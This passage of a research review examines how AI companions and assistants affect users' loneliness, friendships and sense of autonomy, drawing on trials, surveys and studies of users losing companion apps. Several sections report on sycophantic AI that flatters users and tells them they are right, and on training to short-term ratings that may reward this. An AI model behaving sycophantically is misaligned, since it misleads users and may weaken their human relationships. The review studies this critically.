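| 5 | 500 | Tried all three versions briefly and chose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

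The first two studies show that a sycophantic AI supplies what people mostly look for from those close to them. The third suggests how it might then interfere with those relationships. Suppose Dan has a row with his boss, and his app agrees that the boss was out of line. He no longer feels much need to discuss it, and he expects that his sister would need convincing, so he doesn't ring her. He may have lost nothing that evening, but she hasn't had the chance to help him or to mention a problem of her own. The effects are small, and the study measured what people expected rather than whether they contacted anyone.

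In the three-week trial, participants talked with an AI about matters such as relationships, careers and habits. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, a gap of about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers usually measure displacement by time spent with other people, which was about the same in both groups.

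People who used the sycophantic AI were also more inclined to seek personal advice from it. Participants tended to prefer close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. By the end, people were nearly as likely to turn to the sycophantic AI as to those close to them. The difference appeared early and persisted rather than building gradually. Whether people act on AI advice is a separate question about autonomy.

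### How secure is the fall in satisfaction?

The paper's title refers to human interaction becoming less satisfying, but the study compares the effects of a sycophantic AI with those of a neutral one. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 could mean that the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction, but the neutral AI may instead have raised it by helping people see a friend's point of view.

Comparison with the group without AI can't settle this, because that group skipped the weekly surveys, which asked about social satisfaction and seeking advice. The first and last surveys covered feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility (recognising that one may be wrong) and whether people rated themselves above others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no gain in the first two from three weeks with the sycophantic AI, although feeling understood by another person often brings such gains. People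 with the sycophantic AI felt somewhat less understood by others than people with the neutral AI. This difference was nearly as large as some of the statistically significant effects, but too uncertain to show either harm or no effect.

Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, which the team registered in advance but did not include among the four main tests. The result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it needs replication.

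If the effect is real, the researchers think the AI changed people's perceptions rather than their behaviour. They suggest people became less satisfied because the AI made them feel almost as understood as the humans in their lives did. Participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounts for 41% of the fall in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI does not account for it on its own.

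This fits the idea that a flattering AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. But one of the two scores behind that gap is how understood people feel by others, which is almost the same as how satisfied they are with their social lives. Anyone who had a disappointing fortnight with their friends would score lower on both. A fixed test case, such as the woman whose two friends ring every Sunday, would give better evidence.

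Another explanation is that flattery makes people behave worse, so their interactions really do deteriorate. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, one involving live conversations about real conflicts. Affirmation made people less inclined to consider their own part in a dispute. But in an additional study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, a single chat with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a chat with the neutral AI did. The choice of comparison may explain the difference, because an AI that merely refrains from praise should affect a quarrel less than one that tells the user they might be wrong.

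### What this means for relatedness

Neither trial used a need-satisfaction scale. Feeling understood by an AI covers at most the receiving side of relatedness, and only within the app. Satisfaction with real interactions is closer to relatedness outside the app, but it doesn't show whether people cared for anyone or anyone cared for them.

With that caveat, the sycophancy trial is some of the best evidence so far that a companion can appear to meet a need in the app while making that need harder to satisfy elsewhere. It also suggests that researchers who counted only hours or phone calls could miss this effect, since Dan could see his sister as often as ever and feel less content afterwards.

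Kirk and colleagues found no such harm from warmth, but they didn't ask the same question. Their social health score combined loneliness with how many friends and relatives people could call on. A drop in the quality of existing friendships might barely affect that score, especially within a month.

The sense of being understood also changed in opposite directions, declining over four weeks in the warmth trial and rising slightly over three weeks in the sycophancy trial, even though the AI in that trial remembered nothing between chats. The trials used different models, topics and questions. One plausible reason for the opposite trends is that people tire of hearing a machine describe its feelings sooner than they tire of being told they are right.

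### Why early ratings mislead

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single replies or short conversations. A company that compared warm and cool versions after one session would see the warm one lead by 11 points in engagement and choose it. After twenty sessions, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. At that rate it would disappear after about eleven more sessions, although such trends often level off. Users found the two versions equally helpful, and the warm one showed no benefit to their health.

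Short-term ratings can therefore steer models towards whatever is most pleasant at first. Kirk and colleagues used another AI to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behaviour in the newer ones. The typical 2025 model corresponded to about 0.28 on their dial, not far below the setting at which appeal and attachment both peaked. We would expect this trend if training rewarded early appeal, but the trend doesn't prove that it did.

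Letting users choose may not help much. In the last of the five sycophancy studies, people had three exchanges with each unlabeled version, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues argue that such preferences give developers a reason to train for sycophancy and users a reason to rely on it more.

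Users can reasonably prefer a pleasant conversation, and some early ratings change less over time than others. In the warmth trial, average helpfulness ratings stayed fairly stable, though they fell for emotional conversations. Asking users again after a month would be better, but not enough if the AI had changed their standards by then. Developers would also need to ask about sleep, friendships and the rest of users' lives, and compare the answers across randomly assigned versions of the AI.

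Some participants came to like the cool AI, which suggests that people could grow to like a less ingratiating product over time. But these participants were paid to come back, whereas an ordinary user who found it dull could have quickly switched to a warmer one.

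## What do studies of people who already use companions show?

Participants in the warmth and sycophancy trials talked to an AI for a few weeks, at times the researchers chose. People who have picked their own companion may talk to it for hours a day over several years. Researchers can hardly assign that much use at random, so they have to observe these users instead. Most of these observational studies find that people who use AI for company are lonelier or less happy than others, but it is much harder to tell how much of the difference the AI causes.

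### A year of surveys in four countries

The study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* comes closest to showing whether loneliness or companion use came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed the same adults four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia.

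At each survey, participants said how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. Social use included asking for advice on a life decision as well as regular conversation or companionship, so many of these people probably had no ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

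Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. The results depended on the measure.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people went on to use chatbots more | Yes, more use was followed by more isolation |
| Social connection (broader and more stable) | Yes, less connected people went on to use chatbots more | No significant link |

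The evidence that people turn to chatbots when they feel cut off is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them feel worse. Dunn explains the disagreement in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says feelings of emotional isolation come and go, while the broader measure is closer to a stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to change. She expects any changes to be "relatively subtle". If she is right, Dan might feel more cut off after a spring of late nights with his app but still describe himself as someone with good friends.

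As in other panel studies, a long depression could produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Depression might lead Dan to use the app more and then feel more isolated, while hardly changing his view of himself as someone with friends. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moves, break-ups and new relationships, but low mood often occurs without any such event.

The two results may also differ less than they seem. A link can be significant on one measure and not on another even if the true effects are similar, so researchers would need to test the difference directly. Only 979 people, or 46%, completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

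Neither measure is a test of relatedness, though the broader one probably comes closer, and on that one the study found no significant harm.

According to Hedrih, people tended to feel less connected after a break-up, but they didn't use chatbots more. This result fits poorly with the idea that people use chatbots to make up for a loss, so Dan, who downloaded his app because his sister moved abroad, may be less typical than he seems.

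### Companionship on Character.AI

Why people use companions seems to matter at least as much as how much they use them. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The well-being score averages six questions about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. The last three are about social life, so the score is partly a proxy for relatedness.

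Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI's chatbots, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. So people may come to Character.AI for entertainment and still confide in a character.

People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used the chatbots equally intensively. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers instead classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. The paper labels its coefficients as standardised, but its intercepts are around 4.5, so well-being was left in points on the questionnaire's scale. Judging by the spread of answers in the team's later survey, 0.48 points is a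 little under 0.4 SD.

These gaps depend on holding intensity of use constant, and well-being was about 0.27 points higher for each SD increase in intensity. The intensity scale covers time spent and the number of chatbots used, but most of its questions are about emotional connection to the chatbots and their place in daily life. Cheerful people may give higher ratings to all of these. The companionship gap was between 0.2 and 0.3 points in models that adjusted for self-disclosure or network size instead of intensity.

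The gap also varied with how intensively people used the chatbots and how willing they were to share personal matters. The table shows the gap that the coefficients imply between people whose main purpose was companionship and everyone else.

| | 1 SD below average | Average | 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in well-being, by intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Gap in well-being, by self-disclosure | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

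The gap in well-being widens in both rows, but for different reasons. With each additional SD of intensity, well-being was 0.30 points higher among people with other purposes and almost the same among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). With each additional SD of self-disclosure, well-being was 0.30 points lower among companionship users and 0.08 points higher among people with other purposes.

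Both patterns rely on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. Neither was significant when Zhang and colleagues used people's descriptions instead, and the link with intensity wasn't significant in the donated chats either.

### What a single survey leaves open

The donated chats suggest that unhappiness might lead people to disclose more. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% were about emotional distress and 18% about suicidal thoughts. People usually tell a chatbot they are suicidal because they already feel that way. Conversations with little disclosure were more often about philosophy or work stress.

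Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish cause and effect, but the publicity was less careful. Stanford University (2026) wrote that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", which would require knowing how those people felt beforehand or would have felt if they hadn't opened up. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports the researchers' comparison of AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness for a while without nourishing anyone. That might be true, but the survey results would look much the same if unhappy people simply used companions more.

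Randomised evidence suggests a smaller effect. In the warmth trial, people assigned to discuss emotional topics had emotional health 0.09 SD worse than those assigned to discuss politics. The survey gap among people who disclosed a lot was about 0.5 SD. The studies differ in many ways, including the amount of use, but it would be unwise to interpret the whole survey gap as harm.

The survey also left out anyone who had quit Character.AI within a month.

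### The same platform a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, by the same team, could at least account for earlier well-being, because 439 Character.AI users answered a second survey a year later. Earlier use didn't predict current well-being after adjustment for earlier well-being and current use. It did predict current use, and people who currently used the chatbots more had slightly lower well-being. The indirect link through continued use was only about −0.03 SD.

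The team attributes these links mainly to displacement, in which chatbot use replaces time with other people. Consistent with this, each additional SD of current intensity went with 0.17 SD less time spent with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether chatting more led people to see friends less or the reverse.

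Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up a year later, 66% described the relationship in terms of companionship, up from 52% at the start. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship later, even after adjustment for whether companionship was their original purpose. People who start using a chatbot as a pastime can apparently come to use it for companionship.

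Of the 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to have stopped as those who had come for something else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeking companionship generally makes people dependent, though it doesn't rule out dependence in a minority.

### Replika users before and after their first post

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* covers a longer period by using Reddit posts. It compares what Replika users posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community with what similar Reddit users posted.

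Compared with the matched groups, Replika users came to express more emotion and grief, write more readably and focus more on relationships. They also came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

The increase in loneliness and suicidal thoughts is worrying, but it could arise without any harm from Replika. In one post that the researchers paraphrase, someone who had been losing friends and was struggling with loneliness on a fixed income asked whether Replika could help. If many people start using Replika during such a decline, their later posts will express more loneliness whatever the app does. Matching would miss a decline that hadn't yet shown in their earlier posts.

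The apparently good changes are equally hard to interpret. Someone who writes fondly about "her" may mean a new friend or a Replika, and either could be counted as an interest in relationships. Grief might be about a parent or about an update that changed a companion's personality. Although the changes in language are real, they don't measure relatedness.

The researchers also interviewed 15 companion users. Some found emotional support and a place to practise social situations, while others described over-reliance and withdrawal from people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects are "highly context dependent".

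### Five weeks of encouragement

Microsoft ran a five-week experiment that falls between an observational study and a conventional trial. One group used an ordinary AI assistant for emotional conversations. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues report in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* that this group's perceived attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points and their perception of it as empathetic rose by 26. They also became more comfortable seeking personal help and social support from AI.

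Attachment can develop quickly in people who confide in an ordinary assistant like Copilot, though the size of the change varied with factors such as gender and earlier AI use. The change was in how people felt about the AI, and those who confide in Copilot at a researcher's suggestion may differ from those who start on their own.

### Older adults in Guangzhou and young people in 16 countries

Surveys of different age groups have produced opposite results on loneliness. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, in spring 2026. The 168 who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on loneliness than comparable non-users, on a scale that usually runs from 3 to 9.

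The difference was largest among people with few human ties. It was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness, 1.1 at the median and 0.7 at the upper quartile. This fits the hope that companions help such people most. However, well-connected people may already score near the bottom of the scale, which leaves them less room to score lower.

People who start confiding in an AI at 75 may already differ from others their age, for example by having good eyesight, plenty of curiosity or a grandchild who set up the phone. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health, household and digital circumstances, but probably couldn't capture all of these differences. Users may also be counting the AI's company when they answer the loneliness questionnaire's item on how often they lack companionship.

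Among the 168 users, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point of dependence. A user about one and a half points more dependent than another would be lonelier by as much as the average gap between users and non-users. The two findings are compatible because one compares users with non-users and the other compares users with each other. Dependence meant distress when the AI was unavailable or trouble limiting its use. Someone like Irene, who has nobody else to talk to, has more reason to be distressed by an outage, so loneliness may cause a high dependence score as well as result from it.

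Gault reports that in Gallup's survey of young people, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link.

The contrast with Guangzhou may reflect who starts using a companion at each age more than how it affects them. For an older person, talking to an AI can be a sign of being active and well supported. Most young people can use one without help, so loneliness may have more influence on which of them do. The comparisons also differ. Chen and colleagues compared people with similar numbers of human ties, and without that adjustment a survey's results will also reflect the loneliness of people who have few friends. In Gallup's survey, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship.

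Only studies that follow young people over time could settle this, and few exist. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes students who were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they were lonely or in a bad mood, or when they wanted to talk about themselves. Those who often used chatbots socially didn't necessarily become lonelier over time. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, reports that vulnerable young people are especially drawn to AI that talks like a friend, but it didn't follow them to see whether such AI helps them.

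### Could companions deepen social inequality?

If isolated people are more likely to use companions and less likely to benefit, companions could widen the gap between people with many friends and people with few. Three researchers in Singapore make a version of this argument in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they think the usual debate about whether companions are good or bad is misguided, and that researchers should ask who benefits and who bears the risks. In SmarterArticles' account, people with plenty of friends use a companion as a place to rehearse, but it can become the entire social life of someone who has none.

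There is fairly good evidence that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from AI. Folk and Dunn found this pattern on both of their measures. In the Character.AI survey, people whose close network was one standard deviation smaller than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and they also disclosed more. De Freitas notes that 90% of the Replika users in one student sample were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations.

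There is much less evidence that companions are worse for people with few close ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the companionship gap in well-being was 0.29 points among these people and 0.15 among people with many close ties. The difference was far from statistically significant, and they concluded that it was too small to matter. That may be too strong, because even if the average gap is taken as fixed, the plausible range for people with few ties runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

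Their results on intensity suggest the opposite. Each additional SD of intensity was associated with 0.36 points higher well-being among people with few close ties, but only 0.14 points higher among people with many. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the same result means friends made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, and suggest that chatbots may weaken the benefits of friendship. The result is equally consistent with chatbots partly making up for missing friends. The Guangzhou survey also goes against the inequality argument, since users with the fewest ties had the largest advantage.

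Companions could still widen the gap if they did the same harm to everyone, simply because more isolated people use them. The Character.AI figures suggest how large this effect might be. Companionship would be the main purpose of roughly 15% of users with few close ties and 9% of users with many. Suppose it costs each of them 0.22 points of well-being, the estimate after adjusting for network size:

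extra gap between the groups = (0.15 − 0.09) × 0.22 ≈ 0.013 points

The two groups already differ by about 0.98 points because of their networks, so companionship would add little more than 1% to the gap, even if the whole association were causal. The calculation doesn't account for any tendency for isolated people to join Character.AI. But companions would substantially increase inequality only if they harmed isolated people considerably more than others, or if many more isolated people used them.

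Surveys of paid online workers reach few people who hardly speak to anyone, and Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help the severely lonely. It's also unclear whether isolated people would be harmed more than others if companions displaced human contact. A man with two friends would lose half his social life if an app replaced one of them, while a man with ten would barely notice. Irene has no such contact left to lose and might gain the most.

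The Singapore researchers ask the right question and are partly right about who seeks companionship, but the available data don't show that isolated people fare worse. Testing this would require recruiting enough isolated people to study them separately and randomising access to a companion, which takes a very large sample.

### Companion users with satisfied needs

In two surveys, most companion users had close relationships with other people. In the Character.AI survey, 59.5% were in a romantic relationship, and single people were slightly less likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In Gallup's survey, about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% used AI as a companion. At least 26% of the whole sample must therefore have had both, which is nearly four in five companion users.

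People whose needs are met may also be more open to having an AI companion. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study based on a 2023 survey of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. Magnus Liebherr, Ala Yankouskaya, Raian Ali and their colleagues asked how well people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were met, and whether they would let an AI act as a teacher, doctor, mental health adviser or day-to-day companion.

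People who felt more autonomous were more willing to accept an AI as a companion or mental health adviser. Those who felt more competent were more open to an AI doctor or teacher. Worldwide, relatedness didn't reliably predict willingness, though it mattered more in some cultures. This doesn't fit the idea that people accept companions mainly to make up for missing relationships, because people whose need for relatedness was less satisfied should then have been more willing.

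This is one of the few studies to ask about the three needs themselves, but it used single-sentence questions, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the questions meant the same thing in every country. The scenario was also hypothetical, and it described a companion that would support people "in day-to-day tasks", so many respondents may have pictured an assistant that books appointments. Willingness to use such a companion ranged from 32.9% in the Nordic countries to 62.5% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

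People who feel in charge of their lives may worry less about handing part of them to an AI. That would explain why autonomy predicts openness to the idea of a companion, while loneliness predicts who actually turns to a chatbot. It is also another reason to measure all three needs before people start using a companion. If confident, self-directed people adopt companions sooner, a later survey could find that users feel more autonomous than non-users even if companions haven't increased their autonomy.

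## What happens when people lose or give up the AI?

Researchers can avoid comparing users with non-users by starting with people who already use an AI and taking it away from some of them. Unlike a trial of new users, this design can also show whether an established habit has displaced other people in users' lives or users' own abilities, and whether these come back.

Suppose Dan loses his AI companion app after a year of nightly use. If he starts ringing his sister more within a fortnight, the app was probably replacing some of their calls. If he struggles to word a message at first but then finds he can manage, he was probably just out of practice. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the app may never have replaced any contact with other people, or his friends may have got used to not hearing from him.

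### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran between May and July 2026, in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The table shows how the fourteen-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
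| In-person contact | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Competence | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Autonomy | No significant difference at the end | +0.18 |
| Mood | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| General well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference |

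In daily questionnaires, the two-week group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Time spent working didn't change, so the extra contact apparently didn't take time away from work.

In the two-week group, 42% reported better social interactions, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed interactions. About 8% said they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes from relatives or brainstorming with colleagues. In these cases, AI had been replacing people as a source of help rather than companionship, which can happen even to someone who has never thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

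More social contact may explain the fall in loneliness. People who socialised more, or found socialising more satisfying, after the first week tended to be less lonely at the end. But the researchers randomised access to AI, not social contact, and satisfaction with one's social life overlaps so much with loneliness that it explains little.

The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which fits the idea that an established habit displaces more. But the effect did not vary with daily hours of use, even though someone who gives up three hours of AI a day should regain more time than someone who gives up twenty minutes. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

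### Competence and autonomy after the break

The follow-up results are rare randomised evidence on the needs themselves rather than on a proxy. Both groups had been free to use AI again for two weeks by then, so the results suggest that a fortnight's break left people feeling more capable and more in charge of their lives once they had AI back. They don't show that people feel more capable without it.

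That would make sense if people had learned during the two weeks what they could do without help. Someone who has been writing their own emails may return to ChatGPT by choice rather than because they doubt they could manage without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes may take longer than two weeks to appear. But they measured only how competent people felt and did not test whether participants wrote or planned any better.

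The two-week group had also completed a difficult challenge and earned a much larger bonus than the one-day group. Pride in lasting two weeks could make people feel competent and self-directed, however the AI had affected them before. The autonomy result might also partly reflect relief at being free to choose again after a ban. A comparison group paid the same amount to give up something else, such as television, for two weeks would help to separate these explanations.

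The gains could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested several outcomes at several times. After correction for the number of tests, the gain in competence remained significant (adjusted p = 0.022), but the gain in autonomy was right at the usual threshold of 0.05. The unadjusted figures imply plausible ranges of about 0.06 to 0.30 SD for competence and 0.02 to 0.34 SD for autonomy. The paper describes no similar gain in relatedness, which is surprising because people were less lonely and had been seeing more of each other.

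The usage records are another reason for caution. At follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (0.43 SD less). But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records may have been too variable to reveal a difference. But if people exaggerated how much the break had reduced their AI use, they may also have exaggerated its other effects.

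### Drop-out, compliance and the replies

Unequal drop-out is the most obvious threat to the experiment, since 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues used a missing-data method and also reran the comparison with extra weight on participants who resembled those who had dropped out. The reweighted effects were similar in size and in the same direction. The results were also consistent without demographic adjustments.

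These checks make drop-out a less likely explanation for the fall in loneliness, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences. The reweighted analysis also covers the end of the two weeks, not the later follow-up where the needs results appeared. About 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey. The difference in drop-out alone could produce a 0.18 SD gap in competence only if the extra people who left the one-day group felt about 1.3 SD more competent than those who stayed, which is hard to believe.

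One complaint about the method is that the team registered a plan to compare scores at the start and end, then used a model that included every survey in between. The change of model probably didn't create the result, since the reweighted analysis follows the original plan more closely and gives similar estimates.

Compliance was imperfect (81% among those in the two-week group who finished), but this is less worrying because it probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

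The main limitation is that this trial did not study AI companions. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. People who lose a companion may become distressed, rather than turning to family for help as someone who used ChatGPT for recipes might.

### When a company takes the companion away

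Companies have repeatedly but unintentionally run a cruder version of the experiment on companion users. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform altered, restricted or ended people's relationships with an AI. In 11 of these, the platform removed a service, character or model. The most common reason was safety or regulation (15 cases), followed by commercial or organisational trouble (11).

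Such events are natural experiments because the company picks the date, so users don't leave when they happen to feel ready. The researchers could find a clear date and enough Reddit activity for 19 of them. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it, then fitted a model of this form:

expected distress = baseline + earlier trend + changes in comparison forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

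The comparison forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If bad news raises distress everywhere, the model's estimate of the effect of losing a companion shouldn't include that rise.

After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The average increase in stress would have faded in roughly two weeks at the estimated rate, though that rate is uncertain.

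The increases were larger when the company removed or restricted something the relationship relied on. In those events, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a factor about 1.46 times as large as in other events, and the odds of loneliness by a factor 1.35 times as large. Loneliness also rose more when users got no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations. These comparisons depend on a small number of events, so they are less certain than the average increases.

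The analysis describes forums rather than individual users. If distraught users rush to post while contented ones stay quiet, the share of distressed posts will rise even if most users are fine. The researchers also chose some events partly because users had complained about them. Two weeks is long enough to detect shock but too short to show whether anyone ended up seeing more of their friends.

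### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. The app still worked, but companions that had been affectionate now changed the subject. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 a day. The total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and the total mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

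The increase in negativity didn't occur in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the change very probably caused it. But angry customers account for some of it. Of 100 hand-checked posts selected for signs of serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though 32 of those linked the struggles to the changed companion. Some apparently joyful posts were sarcastic or recalled the old Replika fondly.

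To test for a causal effect, the team ran an experiment in which 320 companion users imagined an update to their companion. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when the update made the companion cold, 39 when it did so but users could switch back, and 8 when it changed nothing. Replika restored the feature for existing users in March 2023. The experiment measured what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they would feel.

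When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, users lost their companions with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, who later built the companionship questionnaire, collected written accounts from 58 of them. She found deep grief, although the users knew the companion wasn't a person. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes her summary of their attitude: "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Others were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks worked. Many users said they had turned to the app after a loss or a period of isolation, so its closure may have brought back an unmet need as well as causing a new loss.

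The people who felt bereaved over GPT-4o were using a general assistant. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both.

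These users could have talked to GPT-5 straight away, but many didn't want to. Their reluctance looks more like grief for a particular AI than a craving for any AI that will talk. It also looks like anger at losing a choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A forced removal can itself frustrate autonomy, so some of the distress may come from how the company ended the relationship rather than from what the relationship had done to the user.

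The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and also finds a mixture of attachment, doubts about the replacement and objections to how OpenAI made its decisions. Both studies used posts with a campaign hashtag, so people who were indifferent or quietly relieved hardly appear in either.

Much of the Chinese industry also removed AI companions when new rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 89 posts on the social platform RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users moved their companions to other services or tried to rebuild them from saved conversations, while others stopped investing in such relationships. Saved records often failed to bring back the familiar character.

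Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba shut down Qwen's companions immediately, whereas ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move theirs to a sister app. If researchers had surveyed both groups beforehand, they could have compared what happened to people's friendships depending on whether they had a chance to keep their companions. The two apps' users might have differed in other ways, but the comparison would still have been more informative than posts written after people lost their companions.

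### Does grief show harm?

Grief at losing an AI companion is good evidence that the bond mattered, but almost no evidence of whether it was good for the person. Someone could grieve for a cherished companion whether it had helped them or slowly replaced their friends. People also grieve for parents, dogs and houses, so grief doesn't prove that they would have been better off without the companion.

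Losing an AI companion is still a harm in itself, but a study conducted only while the app is working won't measure it. A fair assessment of companions should therefore include the risk of losing them, which users can't control.

Cases where people chose to give up their AI companion show that a bond can be both valued and harmful. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who spent more and more time in a fantasy world with an AI knight. He uninstalled the app for his family's sake and wrote, "Now I feel empty."

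To find out which description fits someone, researchers would need to measure that person's needs and relationships before the loss and for months afterward. The table gives possible interpretations of the results.

| Months after the loss | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Grief has faded, and contact with people is as before | A valued bond that had displaced little, or displaced contact that hasn't returned |
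| Grief has faded, and the person sees more of others and feels closer to them | A valued bond that had also displaced people |
| Grief has faded, but the person is lonelier than before | The companion had been providing comfort that nothing has replaced |
| Distress stopped as soon as another AI was available | Reliance on what the AI did, more than attachment to that character |
| The person still can't work or sleep properly | The loss has caused lasting harm, whatever the bond was like |

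The first row shows why researchers need to start measuring people's social contact before they use a companion, if possible. A survey that starts the week before a shutdown can't detect friendships that ended two years earlier.

### Leaving by choice

Researchers can find people who quit an AI companion on their own more easily than people who agree to have one taken away. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more closure in posts about endings that users had chosen. Users who thought a changed companion might be restored often got stuck trying to fix it. But people who choose to leave may already have found something better, so a company can't assume that a goodbye button would give everyone the same closure.

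Some people want to stop using an AI companion but can't. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who gave up Character.AI and returned days or weeks later, often when their mood got worse. Returning like this is closer to dependence than grief is, because the teenagers had decided to stop and couldn't.

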